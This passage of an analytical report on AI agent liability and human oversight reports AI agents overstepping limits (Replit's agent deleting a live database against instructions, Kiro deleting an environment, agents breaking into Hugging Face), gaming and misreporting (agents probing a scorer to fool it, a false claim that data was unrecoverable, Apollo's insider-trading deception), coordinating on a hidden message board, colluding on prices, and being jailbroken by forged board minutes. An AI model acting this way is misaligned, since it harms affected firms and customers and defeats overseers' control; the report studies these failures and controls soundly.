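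One example cited in favor of such limits comes from 1980, when American warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the alert against other warning systems and found that it was false. The example shows why a person should review a machine's conclusion before it leads to an irreversible action. It is weaker evidence against autonomy in ordinary business, where mistakes are usually smaller and waiting for human approval can itself hurt customers.

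A ban on full autonomy in this sense wouldn't cover the bank's agent, which uses tools that other people built. The broader argument still applies, because the bank could have kept most of the agent's usefulness without letting it reject claims.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in Science, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) consider a more extreme danger, posed by agents that learn to maximise a reward by planning over long periods. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind might find that the surest way to keep receiving the reward is to stop people from interfering with it. Testing offers little protection, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over, and a test that gives the agent a real opportunity to escape control is itself dangerous. They conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this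 kind, and should control the resources needed to build them.

The point about tests has become harder to dismiss. The cyber agencies warn that agents based on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and the Hugging Face attack began inside one. Neither fact shows that today's agents seek long-term control over their rewards, and regulators would find it hard to decide when an agent is too capable. The proposal makes most sense as a rule for a few frontier developers and would be of little help to a bank choosing dispute software.

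Microsoft has proposed limits for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports on a draft code from September that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model would have to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

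An agent that followed this code would be easier to stop and less likely to look for loopholes in its restrictions. But the bank had no rule against closing claims, so the agent could still have cut the backlog by closing them, without working around any restriction.

The cyber agencies' advice is stricter for ordinary firms. They recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and first considering whether the firm could drop a low-value process. Card disputes involve financial records and money that customers may need urgently, so a British bank that followed this advice literally would probably not use agents for them.

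### Deciding when to stop

A stop button works only if a person or software detects a problem. The bank's manager could have suspended the agent at any time during the weekend but had no reason to think anything was wrong. The cyber agencies therefore recommend automatic triggers that reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

Someone has to define "unexpectedly" beforehand. Jenkins and colleagues argue that organisations can't identify a deviation without explicit boundaries on what an agent may do. The bank bought the agent to clear a backlog and would have expected closures to rise, so before the failure it might have chosen a cap of 500 closures a day instead of 50. That would have let through 1,000 of the 1,200 wrongful closures. A better trigger might be the proportion of claims the agent rejects. If staff normally reject three in ten, the software could pause the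 agent whenever it rejects more than five in ten, however quickly it works. A real wave of false claims would also pause it, so the bank would have to accept some false alarms.

IMDA suggests refusing an action by default when the people who should approve it are unreachable, a precaution that requires less foresight. On a Saturday with no dispute staff on duty, the agent would have left every closure until Monday. The bank would have needed only to decide that closures need a person's approval, not to predict why the agent might close valid claims.

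Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If the bank suspends the agent halfway through a case, the agent may have told the customer to expect a refund but not sent the payment. Valid claims will wait while the agent is idle. A safe stop therefore needs a procedure for unfinished work and enough staff to take it over.

### What the controls would have cost the bank

The controls differ greatly in how much of the weekend's harm they would have prevented and how much of the agent's work they would have taken away.

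| Control | Effect on the 1,200 closures | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and activity log | Prevents none, but shows which claims to reopen | Storage, security and privacy safeguards |
| Daily cap of 50 closures | Limits them to 100 | A slower reduction of the backlog |
| Pause when rejections exceed five in ten | Stops them early on Saturday | Occasional false alarms |
| One-working-day hold | Prevents them if staff check the batch on Monday | Later decisions for every rejected customer |
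| Staff approval for every closure | Prevents them if staff notice the errors | About 100 hours of work, at five minutes a claim |
| Agent designed to obey the law | Prevents them only if the agent recognises valid claims | Depends on the developer |

Requiring staff to approve closures would have protected customers most directly, though that protection depends on staff catching the agent's errors. It would also have removed much of the saving the bank wanted. But the bank could let the agent pay refunds of up to £500 by itself and send only proposed rejections to staff. Mistaken refunds would then cost the bank money, within a limit it had chosen, while customers would be much less likely to lose money because of an unchecked decision.

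Some companies already divide work in this way. IMDA describes how Dayos, which sells automation software, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos has a commercial interest in presenting its product as safe and useful. A wrongly reset password also matters less than a wrongly rejected fraud claim. OCBC, a Singaporean bank, is more cautious in its private banking business. Its agents draft reports on where customers' wealth came from, but staff check the drafts and make the decisions.

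## Can anyone foresee and control what an agent will do?

A firm can often predict that its agent will make a certain kind of mistake without being able to predict any particular mistake. Fraser meant kinds of harm when calling the dangers of companion chatbots easy to see. Matthias's example is a particular act, in which a Mars vehicle drove into a hole that nobody had sent it towards. Both writers could be right about the same agent, so evidence that agents surprise people doesn't settle whether the harm was foreseeable.

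### Types of harm and particular acts

British courts have dealt with this distinction for decades. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole in Edinburgh under a tent, with paraffin lamps nearby. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp inside and it fell down the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody would have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords held that the Post Office was liable because burns from a lamp were a foreseeable type of harm. Soon afterwards, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a lid fell into a vat of molten chemicals and caused an eruption that injured a worker. The Court of Appeal found for the employer because, although a splash was foreseeable, the chemical reaction that caused the eruption was not.

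The hypothetical bank would therefore want a court to define the type of harm narrowly, for example as closures caused by an error code from a busy server.

The three kinds of duty need different amounts of foresight.

| Duty | What someone must have been able to foresee for a breach | Where foresight still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome duty | Nothing | Choosing limits that keep the losses small |
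| Care duty | The type of harm, so that a reasonable precaution was possible | Knowing roughly how often the harm occurs |
| Process duty | Nothing, if the firm skipped a required step | Writing the steps, which the legislator or regulator has to do in advance |

None of them requires a firm to predict the particular act. Wrongs that depend on knowledge or intention, such as fraud, come closer to requiring it.

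The same distinction applies to control. The bank controls a type of harm if it can cap closures or take away the agent's power to close claims. It controls a particular act only if someone or something can recognise an individual bad closure and stop it, which is much harder.

### An agent that ran a shop

In spring 2025 the developer Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and used the messaging service Slack to deal with customers, who were Anthropic staff. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, did the physical work and played the part of the wholesaler. The agent's instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy.

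The agent lost money. In a chart of its net worth from 13 March to 17 April, reproduced by The Decoder, the steepest fall came when it bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than they cost. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, even though they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

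On 31 March the agent reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this behavior.

The failures that cost money were the easier ones to foresee. Anthropic suspects that Claude gave discounts because it was trained to be helpful, and a shopkeeper who knew about that training might have expected it to have trouble refusing them. Hardly anyone would have predicted that Claude would say it would deliver products in person wearing a blazer, but that claim did no financial damage.

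Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, covers newer models with better tools. The agent running the shop could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks at a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. A second agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as the first agent and had many of the same blind spots.

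The improved agents still nearly broke the law. An employee proposed agreeing in advance on a price for January's onions, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. Nobody could reasonably have foreseen an onion contract, but a company that lets an agent make deals can foresee that the agent will eventually agree to an unlawful one, and can require a person to approve any new kind of contract.

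The Wall Street Journal ran the shop in its newsroom for three weeks from mid-November 2025. Nearly 70 journalists tried to manipulate the agent, according to Joanna Stern's account, carried by To Vima. One persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine. Another invented a company rule that required it to stop charging, and the agent cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave them away and lost more than $1,000 overall.

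Gardhouse and colleagues attribute those losses to the improved system that had done well in Anthropic's offices, but according to Stern they happened in the first week, when the shop still ran on the old model. The newer model and its chief executive arrived afterwards and resisted for a while. Then a journalist produced forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers, and the agents made everything free again. Better models and tools reduced ordinary errors a good deal, but did not protect the shop from determined deception.

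A trial like this can show that a failure happens outside a laboratory, but not how often, because it followed only a few shops, customers were often trying to make the agent fail, and Anthropic kept changing several things at once. An Anthropic manager also told Stern that the agent had fewer guardrails than the models the company sells. On the other hand, people trying to defraud a bank would have more to gain than the shops' customers did.

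### Simulated markets

Researchers can run a simulation hundreds of times and change one condition at a time, which they can't do in a real shop. The UK regulators' warnings about agents that fix prices are based on simulations of this kind. In its March 2026 foresight paper, the DRCF warned that agents may learn to collude even when the companies that built and used them didn't intend it. It added that a network of agents can cause harm even if each agent appears benign by itself.

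The law firm Lewis Silkin's commentary *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) lists other conduct from the paper, including stealing other users' credentials, fabricating emails and hiding messages inside ordinary text. The firm calls these real behaviours of models already in commercial use, but acknowledges that researchers observed them in simulations.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents built on language models set prices as rivals in a simulated market. The agents soon set prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. Small changes to seemingly innocuous phrases in their instructions substantially changed how high the prices went. A retailer therefore can't tell from its instructions whether its agent will compete, but it can compare the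 agent's prices with its own costs and its rivals' prices, and cap what the agent may charge.

In a similar test, researchers at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, gave a language model a simulated share portfolio and an illegal inside tip, and put it under pressure to perform. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023) reports that the model often traded on the tip and then hid its reason from its manager.

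These experiments can isolate causes, but they are poor at estimating risk in ordinary business because their designers decide how many sellers compete and how tempting the tip is, while real markets have new entrants, impatient customers and auditors. Their legal effect doesn't depend on realism, however. Once researchers have published evidence of a type of failure and regulators have repeated the warning, a firm that puts an agent in charge of pricing will struggle to argue that such a failure was unforeseeable.

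The law firm Lewis Silkin sees a practical consequence for contracts, most of which promise that a system will behave as specified. Lawyers now have to distinguish between what an agent "was told to do and what it chose to do", and decide who pays for the agent's choices.

### How consistently agents repeat a task

An agent's average score doesn't show how dependable it is. If an agent handles a request correctly 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, its chance of getting eight such requests right in a row is about 43%. Researchers measure dependability by giving an agent the same task repeatedly and counting only the tasks it completes every time. In 2024 trials on τ-bench, a test based on customer service, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks on a single attempt and fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks in all eight attempts.

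That model is long out of date, and agents have become far more capable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, tested 14 models on two benchmarks. It used 12 measures of whether an agent repeats its results, copes with small changes to a task, fails in predictable ways and keeps its errors minor. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Developers have since released stronger models, so the finding may not describe the newest agents, but it is still evidence that capability can improve without a similar gain in reliability.

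For the bank, the pattern of errors matters as much as the rate. If an agent always mishandles the same tenth of disputes, such as those involving foreign currency, the bank can send those to staff and let the agent handle the rest. If it mishandles a random tenth, the bank can't tell in advance which disputes will go wrong, so it must check them all, limit the damage or accept the loss. It can still set aside money for the errors, as insurers do for accidents they can't individually predict.

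Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that legal standards capture any of this. The EU AI Act measures performance by accuracy, consistency and robustness, and they consider all three a poor fit for agents, though robustness comes closest. Accuracy makes sense for software that sorts photographs, where each answer is right or wrong, but there is no set of correct answers for an agent running a shop. Consistency doesn't show that an agent is performing well, because it could consistently make the same mistake, such as giving away stock every week.

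### Two failures at work

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which he had told to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company separated the databases its agent uses for development from those that customers depend on.

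Amazon's cloud business had a comparable failure that December. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a system that customers use to track their spending. The agent decided to delete the environment and rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours in part of China. Amazon blamed user error, saying that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool.

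Incident reports are flawed evidence because they come from people with something to sell or defend, and nobody counts the days when agents worked properly. But both accounts describe a familiar type of harm, since engineers have deleted live data by mistake for as long as there have been databases, and an ordinary restriction on access would have prevented it in either case. Amazon's defence amounts to saying that people had the means of control and set it wrongly, which makes it harder for a company to blame the machine.

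### The attack on Hugging Face

Developers should be better able than a bank to foresee and control an agent, because they train the model and can read its internal records. The events of July 2026 have tested that assumption more severely than any others so far.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models, including an unreleased research model, could find weaknesses in software. All of them ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products. According to Redwood Research, which investigated with the evaluator METR, the experiments that began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

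The agents had got stuck on hard tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI found that agents seldom gave up on such tasks, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked.

METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents had already found a way to produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI adds that its scorer didn't perform the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have raised their scores. It is hard to imagine a risk assessment predicting that agents would attack another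 company to defeat a check that did not exist.

The type of behaviour was much less surprising. Researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems may earn rewards in ways their designers never intended, which is called reward hacking. In its review afterwards, OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had both increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

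OpenAI also had warnings in the weeks before. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. Staff repaired the service, which incidentally wiped the board, and testing resumed. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for that response did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant. Employees had seen the problem, but their knowledge had not reached the people who could stop the tests. Lawyers describe the same accountability gap between a bank and its suppliers, but here it occurred within one company.

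OpenAI also did not know about the attack while it was happening. Forlini reports that OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, to ask as a customer whether OpenAI's data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause, and the next day it established that its own agents were responsible. It later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

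Testing one agent by itself would probably not have revealed the danger. Fewer than one agent in 25 joined the attack, and many did so after reading what others had posted. OpenAI describes one exchange in which an agent held back because the action looked unauthorised, and another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The UK regulators described this network effect in March, and here it happened outside a simulation.

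### When a testing company makes the mistake

Other developers then searched their records. In more than 141,000 test runs, Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). Meta disclosed one, and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May.

These cases have a more mundane explanation than OpenAI's. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests, said it had invented a company for the models to attack and mistakenly given it a name that matched a real internet domain. Some of the test environments were also accidentally connected to the internet. Google says that Gemini took the real companies for authorised targets and stopped once it determined that they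 were real. Google doesn't regard the behaviour as misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing aims its developer didn't intend.

If that is right, the agents did roughly what their instructions called for, and people had pointed them at the wrong target. People can check a domain name and disconnect a test from the internet without understanding how language models work. The episode also shows that a fault at one supplier can affect several developers at once. None of the developers made the problem public until after the Hugging Face attack.

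Anthropic's figure of three incidents in 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000, shows why ordinary testing misses rare failures. If a bank's agent failed seriously at that rate and the bank tested it on 1,000 old claims, the bank would have about a 2% chance of seeing a failure. If the agent then handled a million claims a year, the bank should expect about 21 serious failures a year. The rate for dispute handling would differ, perhaps greatly, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare fault. A firm can therefore run a sensible test honestly, pass it, and still know only that the fault isn't common.

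Agents have also caused trouble on tasks unrelated to hacking. In July 2026 Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site, where the model submitted a form offering information about an unsolved murder. The site marked it as spam. Someone assessing the risks beforehand might well not have predicted a false murder tip, but a system that fills in forms on random live websites will obviously submit some it shouldn't.

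Developers did have some blunt control. OpenAI could decide whether to run the tests, how well to isolate them and when to stop, even though it could not steer each agent. On 26 September it announced a pause in training its most advanced models, and two days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. Regulators could hold a developer responsible for decisions like these without asking it to predict what any agent will do.

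### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state argues that poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta also called the attack predictable, while the complaint alleges that OpenAI knew well that the models "do not behave predictably" and tested them anyway in a flawed environment without proper oversight. These claims can both be true if the type of harm was predictable but the agents' particular acts were not. In that case, a developer that knows its agents are unpredictable has a reason to take precautions and can't use that unpredictability as an excuse.

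California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on two laws. One prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and the other allows the state to act against a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Part of the case concerns whether OpenAI was honest, rather than whether it could foresee what its agents would do. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. A court can decide that claim by comparing what the company knew with what it told people.

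The state wants orders that would change how OpenAI works, repayment of money, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The orders matter more than the penalty. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size, though a court might count violations differently.

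Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also quotes a spokesperson on the steps OpenAI has taken since July, including detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. If every laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it was unforeseeable. The reply may still help OpenAI argue that it took as much care as its competitors, although they could all have been careless.

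The court has not yet ruled on any of this, and it should judge foreseeability by what OpenAI knew or ought to have known when it restarted the tests in July, not by what everyone learned afterwards. Google's incidents had already happened by then but were not public. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health statistics portal on 18 June, though it is unclear when the company found out. The strongest evidence of foreseeability is the message board and the internet access that OpenAI's own staff had noticed in May. Developers who run such tests now cannot plausibly claim that this type of harm was unforeseeable, whether or not a particular statute covers harm done in testing.

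## Can human supervisors catch an agent's mistakes?

If nobody can predict an agent's particular mistakes, someone has to notice them as they happen. Lawmakers mostly give this job to people. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can supervise them, and British financial regulation holds named managers responsible for failures in their areas. Both assume that a competent person reviewing an agent's work will usually notice its mistakes. Researchers have been testing that assumption, with mostly discouraging results.

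### What the EU AI Act asks of supervisors

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the integrator, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A supervisor must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret the output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The supervisor should also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a suggestion because a machine made it. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the user firm to carry out.

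Article 26 requires the firm using the system to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Gardhouse and colleagues see a mismatch between the two articles, because the provider must design for oversight and tell the firm how to do it, but in their view the firm is not clearly obliged to carry out every measure. If the maker of a loan-assessment agent specified that two staff members should confirm each refusal, a bank could, on this reading, appoint one well-trained person to watch a dashboard and still comply.

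The gap may be narrower than that. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures, so a bank that ignored the two-person rule would arguably be breaching the instructions. Article 26 also leaves firms free to organise their own staff when implementing the provider's measures, which implies that legislators expected firms to implement them. Courts are unlikely to settle the point soon, because the EU has postponed these obligations until at least December 2027.

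Gardhouse and colleagues also object that Article 14 depends on a person being able to follow what the system is doing in real time. This practical objection is harder to answer. A person could have kept up with the invented bank's agent, but many agents take thousands of steps an hour or pass work to other agents.

Enforcement is difficult too. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that supervisors seem to be responsible for checking a system against the accuracy its provider expects, but for some tasks nobody agrees on the right answer. A supervisor who approved a doubtful decision may have deferred to the machine or simply agreed with it. For now, expert testimony appears to be the only workable way to prove automation bias. An inspector can much more easily confirm that a firm appointed and trained a supervisor, so in practice the duty may become a duty to follow procedure.

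### Named managers in British finance

The UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016, after a financial crisis in which few senior bankers faced personal consequences, and later extended it to most financial firms. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and the firm must set out that manager's responsibilities in a formal statement. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally by showing that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. Firms must also certify each year that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs, and basic conduct rules apply to most other employees.

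Regulators can use these powers against managers who relied on a supplier. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure the company running the move was ready. The invented bank's head of disputes would be in a similar position after accepting the integrator's word that its agent was safe.

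No firm that responded to the FCA's review of AI wanted to change this model of accountability. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, agrees that it works well while AI assists staff or makes recommendations to them. The review uses Feng and colleagues' scale, which describes the person's role. Oversight becomes more challenging at level four, where the person approves what the AI has prepared. At level five the person only observes, and "meaningful human control" is "likely to be difficult to evidence", although the manager remains accountable.

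The bank's manager, who watched the backlog shrink, was an observer in this sense, even though the agent was only at the DRCF's third level. Mills expects firms to keep human approval or review for higher-risk work, such as disputed transactions.

A senior manager can take reasonable steps without following every decision. Test results, a cap on closures and a record of sampled files would all be evidence of this. Firms told the review that they want clearer guidance on how much evidence is enough. Mills also thinks personal accountability could restrain firms that would otherwise treat fines as a cost of growth. If the bank kept £60,000 because customers never complained, it might consider an occasional fine worthwhile, but the manager named on the statement probably would not.

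### People who follow automated advice

Doubts about human supervision predate AI agents. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they are most needed. In 2022 the scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't perform the prescribed oversight, and that the policies give agencies a reason to use flawed algorithms while shifting responsibility to front-line staff. Green wanted agencies to show that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

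A large experiment supports Green's doubts. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received fair recommendations and others discriminatory ones. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Although they rejected almost half of the recommendations, their rejections did not remove the discrimination.

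The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Other studies find less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed an AI system's wrong advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real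 jobs.

Experienced dispute staff might therefore do better than the average participant, though Gaudeul and colleagues also studied professionals making familiar kinds of decisions. The West Point experiment measured only whether people followed bad advice, whereas an agent's supervisor often has to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out.

### People who review an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could catch a coding agent's mistakes. They gave 36 people six small programming tasks each and an agent to do the work. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

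Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Those who found the defect had spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Self-described advanced programmers caught 57% and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A firm should therefore choose supervisors who know the work, even if they have seldom used AI agents.

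A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but it fits what other participants said in interviews. One admitted to becoming "mindless" after seeing that the AI was doing a good job.

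One possible remedy is to give supervisors better information. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking an agent that looks things up and carries out tasks on the web. In an early trial, the agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in a shopping basket. The participant believed the log, although the basket held two. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each.

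Twelve employees of a large technology company compared the new interface with the old one. They judged 77% of the agent's answers correctly with the new design and 73% with the old, a difference too small to mean much with so few participants. They were also more confident with the new design, especially when they accepted a wrong answer. The green ticks may have contributed, because the interface showed one whenever the agent wrongly assessed a requirement as met.

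A clerk at the bank who reads only the agent's reason for closing a claim can check whether it sounds sensible, but has to open the customer's evidence to find out whether it is true.

All of these people worked on set tasks with little at stake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on oversight for either using artificial exercises like these or being purely conceptual. A clerk who will have to deal with an angry customer has more reason to be careful than a volunteer. But the clerk may also be tired after reviewing a hundred files that day, and few experiments last that long.

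### Approving actions one at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task.

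Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to find out whether people were reading the requests. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had run.

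Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing human approval with that check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a disaster would have had no consequences for them. But the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, and it matches what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

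Many experienced users seem to have stopped approving each step. New users of Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share exceeds 40% among people who have used it 750 times, according to the software company Cosmic's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They let it work and step in when something looks wrong. This may be a sensible way to supervise a programming task that the user understands and can watch. But it requires someone to be watching, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

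The bank might have done better to have the manager review a plan instead of single actions. On Friday evening, the agent could have described how it meant to clear the backlog, including its grounds for closing a claim, and waited for the manager's approval. A manager is much more likely to question a rule such as "close any claim without a phone number" when reading it in a plan than when approving the 300th closure under it. But approving a plan protects customers only if the agent follows it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that even experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

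### What review would have cost the bank

Reviewing 1,200 closures at five minutes each would take 100 hours, which seven clerks could just manage by working eight hours on both Saturday and Sunday. That assumes the agent closed no other claims. If it had also closed 600 invalid ones, the clerks would have needed another 50 hours to read those as well.

Five minutes is a plausible guess, since participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study took nearly four minutes to check an answer, but it may be too short. If a careful check took 10.8 minutes, the average for people who found the hidden programming defects, the bank would need 216 hours. Reviewing claims is different from reviewing code, but hurrying is likely to make both less accurate.

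Mills lists three ways to involve a person: approving each action beforehand, supervising the work while it is under way, and reviewing exceptions. The table applies these to the bank, with random sampling as the form of supervision.

| Method | Files to read | Staff time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every closure | 1,200 | 100 hours | Tired staff approve bad closures |
| Check every twentieth closure | 60 | 5 hours | Misses rare errors, and some customers lose claims before a check finds anything |
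| Review only the tenth that software flags | 120 | 10 hours | Misses errors that nobody thought to flag |

Sampling would have worked well for this failure, even though it looks like the weakest method. The agent was making the same kind of mistake hundreds of times, so a clerk had to recognise only one bad closure to have a reason to suspend it. If the clerk was as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and recognised just 13.6% of the bad closures, they would still recognise the first after about seven checks on average, when the agent had closed roughly 150 claims. A clerk who matched the programmers' 39% would do so when the agent had closed about 50. Either way, more than 1,000 customers would probably have kept their claims open.

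These figures hold only if every closure was wrong and each check was an independent chance to notice the mistake. If half the closures had been correct, the clerk would have needed about twice as many checks. If the clerk misunderstood the refund rules in the same way as the agent, more checks would not have helped. In the programming study, people caught 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another, so some errors are hard for nearly everyone to catch.

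Sampling is much worse at finding rare errors. If only 12 of the 1,200 closures had been wrong, a random sample of 60 would have had a 46% chance of including at least one. A reviewer who catches 39% of errors would have had about a one in five chance of finding any in that sample. Of the methods in the table, only requiring a person to approve every closure would put all 12 errors in front of a reviewer, and the reviewer would probably miss most of them.

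Reviewing flagged cases uses staff time well if the flags are good. Anthropic's automated check did far better than people at spotting dangerous commands, but those commands looked dangerous. A wrongful closure uses the same command as a correct one and differs in the customer's evidence. The bank could flag claims above a certain value, claims from vulnerable customers and any closure that followed an error from the identity check. It would still need to review a random sample to find errors its flags miss.

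### Who takes the blame

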